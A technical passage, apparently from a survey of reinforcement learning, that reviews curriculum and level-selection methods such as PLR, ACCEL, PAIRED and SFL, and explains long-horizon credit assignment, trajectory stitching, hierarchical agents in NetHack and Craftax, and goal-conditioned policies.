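AdA isn't a clean test of model-free learning because its algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict rewards, values and action probabilities a few steps ahead. The AdA team calls Muesli model-based.

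### Kinetix

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a generator of two-dimensional physics puzzles made from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and used PPO to train a model-free agent on them. In every puzzle, the agent controls all the motors and thrusters and must make the green shape touch the blue one but nothing red. These few rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap.

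The Kinetix agent receives a list of the objects in the scene with their exact positions, speeds, masses and so on, whereas the XLand agents learn from images. Success in Kinetix therefore shows that an agent can handle unfamiliar mechanics, but it doesn't test whether the agent can recognise images it hasn't seen before.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 5 billion steps on random puzzles and tested them on 74 handmade ones. The generator could produce any of the handmade puzzles, but the agents never trained on them. The puzzles come in three sizes, from small ones with at most one joint and one thruster to large ones with up to six joints and two thrusters. Agents trained and tested on small puzzles solved most of the handmade ones at the first attempt. Agents solved fewer of the medium ones, and progress on large ones was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suspect that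 a larger share of the large random puzzles is impossible, which would leave the agent with less useful practice.

Broad training succeeded where direct training failed, but only on two of the 74 puzzles. In one of them, a car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained with PPO on this puzzle alone for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained on random puzzles reached it in about 5% of attempts without having seen the puzzle before, and reached it reliably after a little extra practice on that puzzle.

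### How methods choose levels

Unsupervised environment design refers to methods that choose or generate training levels automatically. The simplest is domain randomisation, which draws every level at random from a wide range of parameters, regardless of how the agent is doing. The others score each level based on the agent's play.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a store of high-scoring levels. Some of the time it tries new random levels and adds the best to the store, and otherwise it replays stored ones. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying level i as

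$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{\mathrm{age}_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{age}_j}$$

A level's rank is its place when the store is sorted by score, and its age is how long ago the agent last played it. The constant β controls how strongly the method favours the top of the list, and τ controls how much age counts. Suppose β is 1, τ is 0.3, and the store has three levels with ages of 0, 10 and 30, listed from highest score to lowest. Their replay probabilities are then 38%, 27% and 35%. The lowest-scoring level comes up nearly as often as the highest because its score is the most out of date.

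ACCEL extends this scheme by making small changes to stored levels, scoring the results and keeping those that score well. It usually starts from very easy levels, so difficulty can build up through many small edits.

PAIRED trains a separate network to generate levels. The agent in training and a second agent, the antagonist, both play each level. The generator's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the average return of the agent in training. If the antagonist gets 10 points and the agent averages 6, the generator's reward is 4. The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail.

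Sampling for learnability (SFL) scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on it. A level the agent never solves scores 0, one with a success rate of 0.5 scores the maximum of 0.25, and one with a success rate of 0.95 scores 0.0475. The agent therefore practises mainly on levels it solves about half the time. In Kinetix, SFL regularly tests the agent on 12,288 random puzzles and keeps the 1,024 with the highest scores. This takes many more test episodes than PLR.

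### Why regret has to be estimated

PAIRED's reward is an estimate of regret, and the scores in PLR and ACCEL usually are too. The regret of a policy π on a level c is the difference between the best possible average return and the policy's own:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, c) = J(\pi^*_c, c) - J(\pi, c)$$

Here π*_c is the best policy for that level. Choosing levels by regret avoids impossible ones, which have zero regret because no policy can do better on them. Choosing levels with a low return would favour impossible levels. If the choice of levels and the agent's policy reach an equilibrium, where neither can improve against the other, the agent can provably solve every solvable level, given certain conditions on the rewards. Real training may never reach this equilibrium. A later section covers regret-based training as a remedy for agents that learn the wrong goal.

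To calculate regret exactly, a researcher would need the best policy for every level, and finding such policies is the purpose of training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, examine the two usual estimates. Positive value loss averages the agent's advantages over an episode after setting the negative ones to zero, so it measures how often and how far things went better than expected. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the value predictions with the best return the agent has ever had on the level:

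$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Both can go wrong in a simple case where each level takes a single decision, with 10 points for success and none for failure. The value network can't distinguish the levels, so it predicts 5 for all of them.

| Success rate | True regret, if solvable | Positive value loss | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
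| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.0475 |

Positive value loss ranks these levels in the opposite order to true regret, so the agent returns to the level it has almost mastered. MaxMC can't distinguish between the two levels the agent has solved. If the value network were accurate, positive value loss would be 10p(1 − p), or ten times the learnability, and MaxMC would equal the regret on the two solved levels. Real value networks are somewhere in between. Mead and colleagues note that in practice both estimates favour levels with a high success rate.

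A better value network wouldn't help with the top row, because an agent that has never solved a level can't tell from its own play whether the level is hard or impossible. PAIRED's antagonist can solve some levels that the agent can't, but if both fail, a solvable level looks impossible.

Mead and colleagues propose a different estimate, maximised negative advantage. It is high when the agent seemed to be doing well and then did worse than expected. If the predicted value rises from 5 to 8 and the episode then ends in failure, the score reflects the fall from 8 to 0. An overoptimistic value network could give impossible levels a high score, so levels that the agent has never solved score zero, including those that are hard but possible.

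They trained PPO agents on small random mazes and tested them on eight handmade ones. The new score improved both PLR and ACCEL.

### Replay against random puzzles

Matthews and colleagues also tried PLR and ACCEL in Kinetix, using MaxMC as PLR's score. On the medium and large handmade test puzzles, neither did significantly better than domain randomisation, which trains agents on random puzzles. SFL did better than domain randomisation at all three sizes. On the large test puzzles, agents trained with domain randomisation did worse than a policy that acts at random.

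The likely reason is that most random puzzles have low learnability, while the 1,024 that SFL selected had high learnability throughout training. In the medium size, an agent trained with SFL on a cruder description of the scene beat one trained on random puzzles with the better description, so selection mattered more than how the agent received its observations.

*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, November 2026) reported that PLR did beat random puzzles in Kinetix. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, for which Matthews and colleagues counted solved handmade puzzles over 5 billion steps. The newer paper compared returns on generated puzzles after 2 billion steps, and its version of PLR used positive value loss instead of MaxMC.

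Their measurements also show that regret estimates can be misleading in practice. On large scenes, PLR kept giving high priority to puzzles that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability. Meanwhile, the network was deteriorating. Its weights kept growing, its features became more alike, and its value predictions became worse at ranking episodes by how well they would turn out. PLR calculates its scores from those value predictions, so a deteriorating network may also lead it to choose worse levels.

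Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed how the network learns without changing how levels are chosen. They limited the size of the weights and had the value function predict probabilities for ranges of returns, as HYPER++ does. This improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL, and with purely random puzzles. On small scenes, the unmodified PLR agent's return began to fall after 2 billion steps, while the modified agent's was still rising at 5 billion. Limiting the weights accounted for most of the improvement on large scenes.

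The modified agents also did better on puzzles of sizes they hadn't trained on. They did better in training too, so the higher scores on new puzzles don't show that the generalisation gap shrank. But a comparison between two ways of choosing levels can depend on whether the network can still learn from those levels. All of these experiments used PPO in Kinetix, and the measurements don't establish which of the changes in the network caused the poor results.

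### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In the broadest comparison, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas trained five simulated four-legged robots with the same PPO setup and changed only the method for choosing terrain. They tested each of 14 methods with five runs per robot, for a total of 350 runs. Training lasted 300 million steps for one robot and a billion for each of the others.

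Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. The policy gets no direct information about the terrain and has to react to how the robot's body is moving, although the value network gets a map of the ground during training. An episode succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

Gilewicz and colleagues included two controls that most earlier studies lacked, neither of which adjusts to the agent's performance. One uses random terrain with every feature reduced to a tenth of its full difficulty. The other gives each random terrain its own difficulty, anywhere from flat to full difficulty. They also adapted a hand-designed curriculum, standard in robotics, that gives the robot harder terrain when at least half of its attempts succeed and easier terrain when it covers too little ground.

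The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour. The new random terrain is at a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out terrain consists of seven kinds that no method trained on, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves.

| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
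| Random, easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL scored by learning progress | 64.0 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 30.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random terrain, difficulty made the largest difference. Training on easy terrain instead of the full range added 27 points on Go1, while replaying selected levels from the full range added 11. Selecting among easy levels added almost nothing. The leading method, ACCEL with levels scored by how much the agent's return had recently improved, was not significantly better than easy random terrain.

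The test somewhat favours agents trained on easy terrain, because a quarter of full difficulty is much closer to a tenth than to the full range. But for all five robots, agents trained on the full range were also significantly worse than the best method on full-difficulty terrain, which they had practised on. On Go1, the hand-designed curriculum did best on that terrain, with 19%. Robots presumably need easier ground first because they learn little about stairs if they keep falling over.

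The training methods rank differently on held-out terrain. Training on easy random terrain and using the hand-designed curriculum give almost equal scores on Go1's random terrain, but on the held-out kinds the curriculum is ahead by 7 points for Go1 and 14.5 points for Barkour. Training on mixed difficulty also beats easy terrain on the held-out kinds for both robots, even though it does much worse on Barkour's random terrain. Robots seem to need only easy levels to learn to walk on mild ground, but harder levels as well to cope with unfamiliar ground.

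Selecting levels helps most clearly in Barkour's last column, where PLR scored by learnability leads with 45.2%, more than twice the score from training on random terrain from the same range. The same method does poorly when tested on random terrain, so a researcher who had tested only there would have rejected it.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested each of the five robots on four sets of terrain, and no method was among the best in all 20 comparisons. The hand-designed curriculum was the best or statistically tied with the best in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11 and full-range random terrain in none. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, all 14 methods were within 4 points of each other on the random terrain. PAIRED was never among the best on the other four robots, and it took nearly twice as much computing time because it also has to run its antagonist.

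Some of these differences are hard to interpret. Even a robot that followed its steering commands perfectly would cover the required distance in only about 70% of Go1's test episodes, so the methods scoring just over 60% had little room to differ. Performance on Go1 and Barkour was also still improving when training ended, so longer training might change how the methods rank.

### Levels that chance rarely produces

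Selection methods can only choose from the levels that a generator supplies. Mead and colleagues tested this limit by adding a key and a locked door to their mazes. In most random mazes, the agent can walk round the door and ignore the key. Only the few mazes in which the door blocks the only route teach the agent to fetch the key, and these are much harder.

When PLR used either of the usual regret estimates, it did extremely badly on handmade mazes that required the key. It was the best of the replay methods when it used maximised negative advantage instead. SFL also did poorly, although it had worked well in Kinetix. Mead and colleagues suggest that a success rate reflects only how an episode ends.

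Mazes that require the key become harder to find by chance as mazes grow, so Mead and colleagues developed DEGen, which trains a network to generate them. PAIRED's generator builds a whole level before the agent plays it and then receives a single reward, which makes it hard to learn which wall or door mattered. DEGen's generator builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it receives rewards throughout the episode and gets no misleading feedback about places the agent never visited.

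In plain mazes, DEGen did about as well as the replay methods. In mazes with keys it did better, and its lead grew as the training mazes increased from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. DEGen takes about four times as long to train, but the comparison doesn't reflect this because it counts the agent's updates instead of computing time. DEGen also requires a simple link between the level's parameters and what the agent currently sees, which most 3D games don't have.

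Mitsides and colleagues have a language model write the levels instead. Their agent has to learn Craftax, a survival game with a new world in every episode and a long series of skills to master. Their method, DiCode, repeats the following steps:

1. Pick an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time, but whose existing variations it nearly always fails.
2. Give the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates on the game's various achievements.
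3. Have the model describe a new level and then write it as a program, which can change the map, the starting equipment and even the rules of combat.
4. Discard programs that don't run, and train the agent on the rest.

A level might start the agent deep in the game with a good sword, so it can practise fights it would otherwise never reach. The agent spends 20% of its training on the full game and the rest on new and stored levels. In Craftax, its mean return was 17% higher than the best competing method's, and it won some late fights that earlier methods never won.

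The language model adds knowledge of the game that the other methods lack, including instructions the researchers wrote for it. The agent also trains on the full game, so its higher return shows that well-chosen levels help it learn a long and difficult game, but not that it can transfer its skills to a different one.

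## Why do long tasks make generalisation harder?

A slight loss of reliability on new levels can ruin an agent's results if the levels are long. Suppose a level takes 500 decisions and any mistake ends the episode. An agent that gets 99.99% of its decisions right on the training levels completes 95% of those levels. If its reliability drops to 99.9% on new levels, it completes only 61% of the new levels. At 99%, it completes less than 1%.

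Long tasks are also harder to learn, so the agent has weaker skills to carry over to new levels. It struggles to identify which actions led to a late reward, errors in one value estimate spread to others, and it gets little practice at the late stages.

### When mistakes compound

If each decision is right with probability p, the chance of getting H decisions right in a row is p to the power H. To complete 90% of the 500-step levels, an agent could make only one mistake in about 4,700 decisions. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the same compounding of errors in language-model agents in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*.

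This arithmetic assumes that every mistake is fatal. If a mistake only wastes a step, as in a maze, an agent that moves correctly 99% of the time needs only about 505 steps to make 500 correct moves. If each mistake sends it back to the start, it needs about 15,000 steps on average.

The formula can also overestimate how well the agent will do, because a mistake may take the agent somewhere it never went in training, where it is more likely to make another.

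### Working out which action earned the reward

Linking rewards to the actions that caused them is known as credit assignment. A basic policy-gradient method estimates how to change the network from

$$\hat{g} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - b_t\big)$$

where G is the return after step t and b is the return the agent expected at that point. The return depends on all the later actions as well as the current one, and their effects act as noise.

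Suppose each decision independently earns either 0 or 1 point, with equal probability. With four decisions to go, the return has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the most that one decision can change it. With 400 to go, the standard deviation is 10. The variance is 100 times as large, so the agent needs roughly 100 times as many episodes to judge one decision equally well. The gradient is also a sum of one such noisy term per decision, so in this example its total variance grows roughly with the square of the episode's length.

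Discounting limits the noise in return estimates, because with a discount factor of γ, rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little. That is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 2,000 when it is 0.9995. But a low discount factor also makes the agent neglect the distant consequences of its actions. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, found both problems when they trained PPO on the dungeon game NetHack for 8 billion steps. Returns rose steadily as they increased γ to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values. They think the higher variance of the return estimates probably caused the collapse.

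### Value errors that build up

Bootstrapping reduces this noise, but each value estimate then inherits the errors of the next one. If every update adds an error of ε in the same direction and there is no discounting, the estimate for a state H steps from the goal is wrong by Hε. An n-step target uses n real rewards before it bootstraps:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

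Using n-step targets reduces the number of links in the chain from H, the number of steps to the goal, to H/n. If each link adds an error ε of 0.1, a state 512 steps from the goal has a total error of about 51 with one-step targets and 0.8 with 64-step targets.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a fixed series of states and two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn every correct action. It learned from supplied data that covered all the states evenly, so it did not need to explore.

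On locks with 256 to 4,096 states, one-step DQN got worse much faster than 64-step DQN as the locks got longer. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, especially in states far from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates to the targets helped little or not at all.

### Stages the agent rarely reaches

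An agent can practise the end of a task only if it gets through the beginning. Suppose a game has ten stages and the agent clears each with a probability of 0.8. It reaches stage ten in 13% of episodes, so it plays the first stage more than seven times as often as the last. If it clears each stage only half the time, it reaches stage ten in 0.2% of episodes.

The late stages may also look different from the early ones and need different skills, so practice at the early stages may not carry over. One remedy is to start some training episodes late in the game, as DiCode did in Craftax. Long levels also make the value function more likely to encode the distance to the goal, as in the Ninja example.

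### Does shortening the horizon help?

Park and colleagues next asked whether more data could overcome these problems. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. Their four tasks came from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks for offline learning. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes. Two are puzzles in which pressing a button also switches others on or off. In the fourth, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze.

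Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and one imitation method learned from between a million and a billion recorded steps. None of the four solved all the tasks, and all failed completely with the cubes. Their success rates often levelled off well below 100%. Making the best algorithm's network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, was still not enough to solve all the tasks.

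Using n-step returns improved results on many of the tasks, with the same network and objective otherwise. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on a different set of tasks, including the cubes. Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called SHARSA:

1. A high-level policy, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes several states that the agent could reach n steps later.
2. A value function trained on n-step jumps scores these proposals, and the agent takes the best one as its subgoal.
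3. A low-level policy chooses the individual actions that lead to the subgoal.

SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, but neither mastered all of them. These results concern learning rather than generalisation to new levels. Park and colleagues gave the agents the positions of the robot and objects instead of images, and left out goals that might have required out-of-distribution generalisation.

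Longer returns have a drawback in offline learning, because they measure how well the recorded behaviour did, not how well the agent's own policy would do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, May 2026) proposed predicting the future under the agent's policy instead. A universal horizon model takes a state, an action and a number n, and directly predicts a state that the agent might be in n steps later. An ordinary world model would have to make n predictions in a row, each adding to the errors of the last. A geometric horizon model, an earlier design, also predicts a later state directly, but the user can't choose how many steps ahead it is.

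The table gives success rates in per cent on OGBench's long tasks, with 10 million recorded steps per dataset. The first two methods are model-free.

| Task | One-step returns | Multi-step returns from recordings | Step-by-step model | Geometric horizon model | Universal horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 4 | 1 | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 7 | 14 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
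| 4×6 puzzle | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid in giant maze | 2 | 46 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 22 |

The step-by-step model did no better on average than one-step returns without a model, so learning a model wasn't enough by itself. The universal horizon model had the best average, but did far worse than recorded returns in the humanoid maze. Chung and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's many moving parts make its future hard to predict. On another 25 tasks with poor-quality recordings, one-step and multi-step returns both averaged 23%, while the universal horizon model averaged 39%.

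Chung and colleagues report an average success rate of about 43% across 100 tasks, compared with about 38% for the next-best method, a relative improvement of 14%. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that shortening the horizon can discard information that an algorithm needs to identify the best policy.

### The effective horizon

Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) explains why by analysing a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time acting at random afterwards until the episode ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

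With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

game steps in total. The effective horizon is the lowest H at which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time.

In the first version of a game with ten steps and two actions per step, only one sequence of ten actions earns a point. After the right first action, random play completes the sequence with a probability of 1 in 512. The algorithm needs roughly 512 random games to compare the two possible first actions, so H is about 1 + 9 = 10, and the algorithm needs about 100,000 game steps in total.

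In the second version, each right action earns a point until the first mistake, after which the agent earns nothing. The right first action always earns at least one point and the wrong one earns none, so one random game for each is enough to tell them apart. With k and m both equal to 1, H is 1 and the algorithm needs 200 steps in total. It needs the same number if the game awards all the points at the end, because the returns are unchanged. A long delay therefore doesn't hinder this algorithm, as long as random play shows which action is better.

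Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN on 155 deterministic environments, including short versions of Atari games and individual Procgen levels. In 104 of them, the best policy takes the action that would have the highest expected return if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon also predicted how many steps PPO needed, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier theoretical measure. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this section in under 1.5 million steps, while a worst-case calculation based on the section's full length would suggest about 10²⁵ steps.

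Each agent trained and played in a single environment, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation. An agent might quickly learn a level with a short effective horizon and still fail on the next one.

### From short journeys to longer ones

Short tasks are easier to learn, so it would be useful if agents could train on them and then do longer ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studied this with agents that must reach a given goal. It measured η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance to the goal doubles.

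In a simple navigation task, agents that used straight-line distances between learned features had an η of about 0.5, while an agent called CMD-1 had an η of about 0.8. If η stays constant and the agent always reaches nearby goals, an agent with an η of 0.8 reaches 64% of goals four times as far away and 41% of goals sixteen times as far away. An agent with an η of 0.5 reaches 25% and 6%.

CMD-1 builds a rule about distances into its network. The estimated distance from a state s to a goal g can't be greater than the distance by way of any third state w:

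$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

Distances that obey this rule but may differ in the two directions are called quasimetrics. They can represent one-way routes, such as a drop that the agent can't climb back up.

Myers and colleagues prove that such a policy can extend short journeys to longer ones. The best first action towards a goal is the same as the best first action towards a point along the shortest route to it. A policy that is optimal for all goals up to a distance c can reach a goal twice as far away by first aiming for a point halfway there. Repeating the argument covers distances of 4c, 8c and so on. The proof requires the agent to make short journeys perfectly from everywhere, so the longer ones pass only through familiar places.

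They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals within 10 metres and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept more of their success than others, but none generalised perfectly. Quasimetric networks kept more of their success than standard networks in a winding maze and with a humanoid body.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

An agent can also complete a longer route by combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recorded trajectory goes from A through C to D, and another goes from B through C to E. Neither goes from A to E, but the first covers A to C and the second covers C to E.

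Temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate using later ones, should be able to join the two pieces. With a reward of 1 for reaching E and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent learns from the second trajectory that C is worth 1. The first trajectory leads from A to C, so the agent updates the value of A to 0.9. A Monte Carlo method learns from complete returns. The trajectory that starts at A never reaches E, so the agent doesn't learn from it that E can be reached from A.

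In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) tested methods that don't bootstrap. These methods learn by imitation, treating the action taken before a successful outcome as the right one for reaching it. In the mazes used by earlier studies, most of the test journeys were already in the training data. Ghugare and colleagues made new maze datasets in which each recorded policy stayed within its own region, then tested whether agents could travel between regions.

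Two imitation methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, did poorly on the new journeys. Neither ten times as much data nor a deeper network helped Decision Transformer much. Ghugare and colleagues improved both methods by replacing some of the goals in training. Each new goal was a later state from another trajectory that passed close to the original goal. This raised RvS's success rate in five of six mazes. The method needs a way to measure how close states are, which is hard for images. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead gives the imitation method learned Q-values, which reintroduces value learning.

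In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested temporal-difference methods, which Ghugare and colleagues had not done. They used a grid in which the agent picks up boxes and puts them down. In training, the agent moved boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two moves like those in training.

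With one box, DQN was almost perfect in both training and the test, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test. DQN's test performance fell as the number of boxes grew, and reached 0% with four. Agents often moved one box diagonally before the others had reached the neighbouring quarter. This left the boxes in an arrangement that had never come up in training, and the agents failed.

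A second experiment avoided unfamiliar arrangements. The agent trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods had small generalisation gaps too, and a larger value network narrowed the gap for both kinds of learning. This suggests that networks can connect separate experiences by representing similar states alike, even without bootstrapping. Quasimetric distances made results worse here, perhaps because every move in this grid is equally easy to reverse.

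Temporal-difference learning couldn't reliably join familiar pieces even in the grid, which is far simpler than most games. The theory assumes that the agent stays in states it knows, but a single early mistake was enough to take it to an unfamiliar one.

### NetHack and Craftax

NetHack and Craftax have all of these difficulties. Every episode takes place in a new world, so a low score mostly reflects how hard the game is to learn.

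According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Craftax-Classic has 17 actions and one floor, while the full Craftax game has 43 actions and nine floors. In Classic, the player gathers materials and makes tools while finding food and fighting monsters. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a PPO score of 24.8% after 5 million steps.

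Much longer training helps, but the last achievements remain difficult. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a PPO agent trained for 100 billion steps on Classic obtained almost every achievement in each episode. It still struggled to eat a plant it had grown and to collect a diamond, each the last step in its chain. 10 billion steps into training, it collected a diamond in 35% of episodes. The agent received a symbolic description of the world, so poor image recognition can't explain the failures.

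Better exploration helps in the full game. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes RePPO, a variant of PPO that keeps its actions more varied. After a billion steps, it outperformed PPO without exploration bonuses and was competitive with versions of PPO that had them.

NetHack is much longer. People who win typically take 10,000 to 100,000 turns. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers usually reward the game's score instead, but an agent can raise its score indefinitely by staying on the first floor and killing weak monsters. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore also reports a measure of progress through the game.

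Matthews and colleagues rewarded agents for revealing new parts of the map. After 40 billion steps, PPO entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on one of floors 2 to 4, in fewer than half of its episodes. This is probably because it had learned to always go down and never went back if it missed the entrance. It also rarely reached the Oracle, a character on one of floors 5 to 9 in a game with more than 50 floors.

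### Do hierarchical policies help?

In a hierarchical policy, a controller makes occasional high-level choices and a lower-level policy carries them out. If the controller acts every 50 steps, it makes only ten decisions in a 500-step task, which makes credit assignment easier. But mistakes still compound. If each action is 99% reliable, each 50-step block succeeds 61% of the time, and ten in a row succeed less than 1% of the time, so the controller has to detect a failed block and be able to try again.

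A hierarchy can also limit what the agent can do. Matthews and colleagues cite a theorem that splits an agent's total shortfall from the best possible play over T steps into two parts:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_{\text{controller}}(m) + T\,\big(V^* - V^*_{\Omega}\big)$$

The first part comes from having to learn to make the m high-level choices. The second comes from behaviour that the lower-level policies can't produce, so training the controller more doesn't reduce it.

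The largest-scale evidence that hierarchy helps comes from NetHack. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained a hierarchical agent, SOL, on 30 billion frames. Its controller chooses one of several lower-level policies and how long to follow it. Each of these policies learns from its own reward, which the researchers specified in most of the experiments. SOL did significantly better than agents without a hierarchy.

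Matthews and colleagues extended SOL by letting the controller mix rewards instead of choosing one. It could combine rewards for exploring, returning to higher floors, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The new agent learned more slowly at first but overtook both PPO and SOL after about 5 billion steps. It was the only agent that often visited both the Mines and the Oracle. It also found Sokoban, a branch that the player enters by going up a staircase, about twice as often as the next-best agent.

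However, the improvement didn't seem to come from planning further ahead. Changing the controller's discount factor had little effect, and even with a value close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent beat PPO with PPO's best value of 0.9995. Adding more rewards to the mix generally helped, which suggests the hierarchy improved exploration by letting the agent try more kinds of behaviour.

An agent can get some of this benefit without a hierarchy. When Matthews and colleagues gave PPO an extra reward for going back up a floor, it entered the Mines far more often but still rarely reached the Oracle.

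## What happens when the goal changes?

A policy trained for one reward takes in only observations, so if the platform game starts rewarding a gem instead of the coin, the agent acts just as before. Its value function doesn't help, because it still predicts the reward from coins.

One remedy is to give the policy a description of the goal. Another is to have the agent learn where its behaviour leads, so it can estimate that behaviour's value under a new reward. Neither addresses a less visible problem. The training levels may be consistent with several goals, and the agent may learn one that its designers didn't intend.

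### Policies that take a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) receives a goal g along with the state. The goal might be a position, a picture or a sentence. Each training episode sets a goal and rewards the agent for achieving it, so one network learns many tasks. Experience from pursuing one goal can also help the agent learn to reach another. For example, if the agent tries to reach a gem but ends up on a ledge, it can use that attempt to learn how to reach the ledge.

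The way a goal is described to the agent limits which new goals it can follow. If each task is identified only by a number, a new number gives the network no information about the task, just as a new seed does not describe a level's layout.

Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, tests agents on both familiar and new tasks. In its multi-task tests, MT10 and MT50, one policy learns 10 or 50 tasks, receives a label for each, and is scored on those same tasks. A high score shows that one network can learn many tasks, but not that it can perform a new one. In ML10 and ML45, the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five others. It gets some practice episodes to work out each new task, so the test isn't zero-shot. Because there are only five held-out tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one of them raises the average success rate by 20 percentage points.

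Describing goals with reusable parts gives an agent some basis for following new combinations of those parts. For example, an XLand agent might learn "hold the purple sphere" and "stand near the yellow cube" from separate goals, then use what it learned to follow a goal that requires both. Natural-language sentences also have reusable parts, but they can be ambiguous, a problem that formal logic avoids.

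### Instructions in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic builds instructions from symbols, which are true or false at each moment, and operators such as "until". The following formula tells an agent in a grid world to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava:

$$\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(\text{egg} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{pickaxe} \wedge (\neg\text{lava}\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{door})))\big)$$

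Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". A picture of the grid doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the egg. A rewriting rule solves this by deleting each part of the formula once the agent has completed it. After the agent visits the egg, only the part about the pickaxe and the door remains. The policy receives the current picture and the remaining formula, so it needs no other memory.

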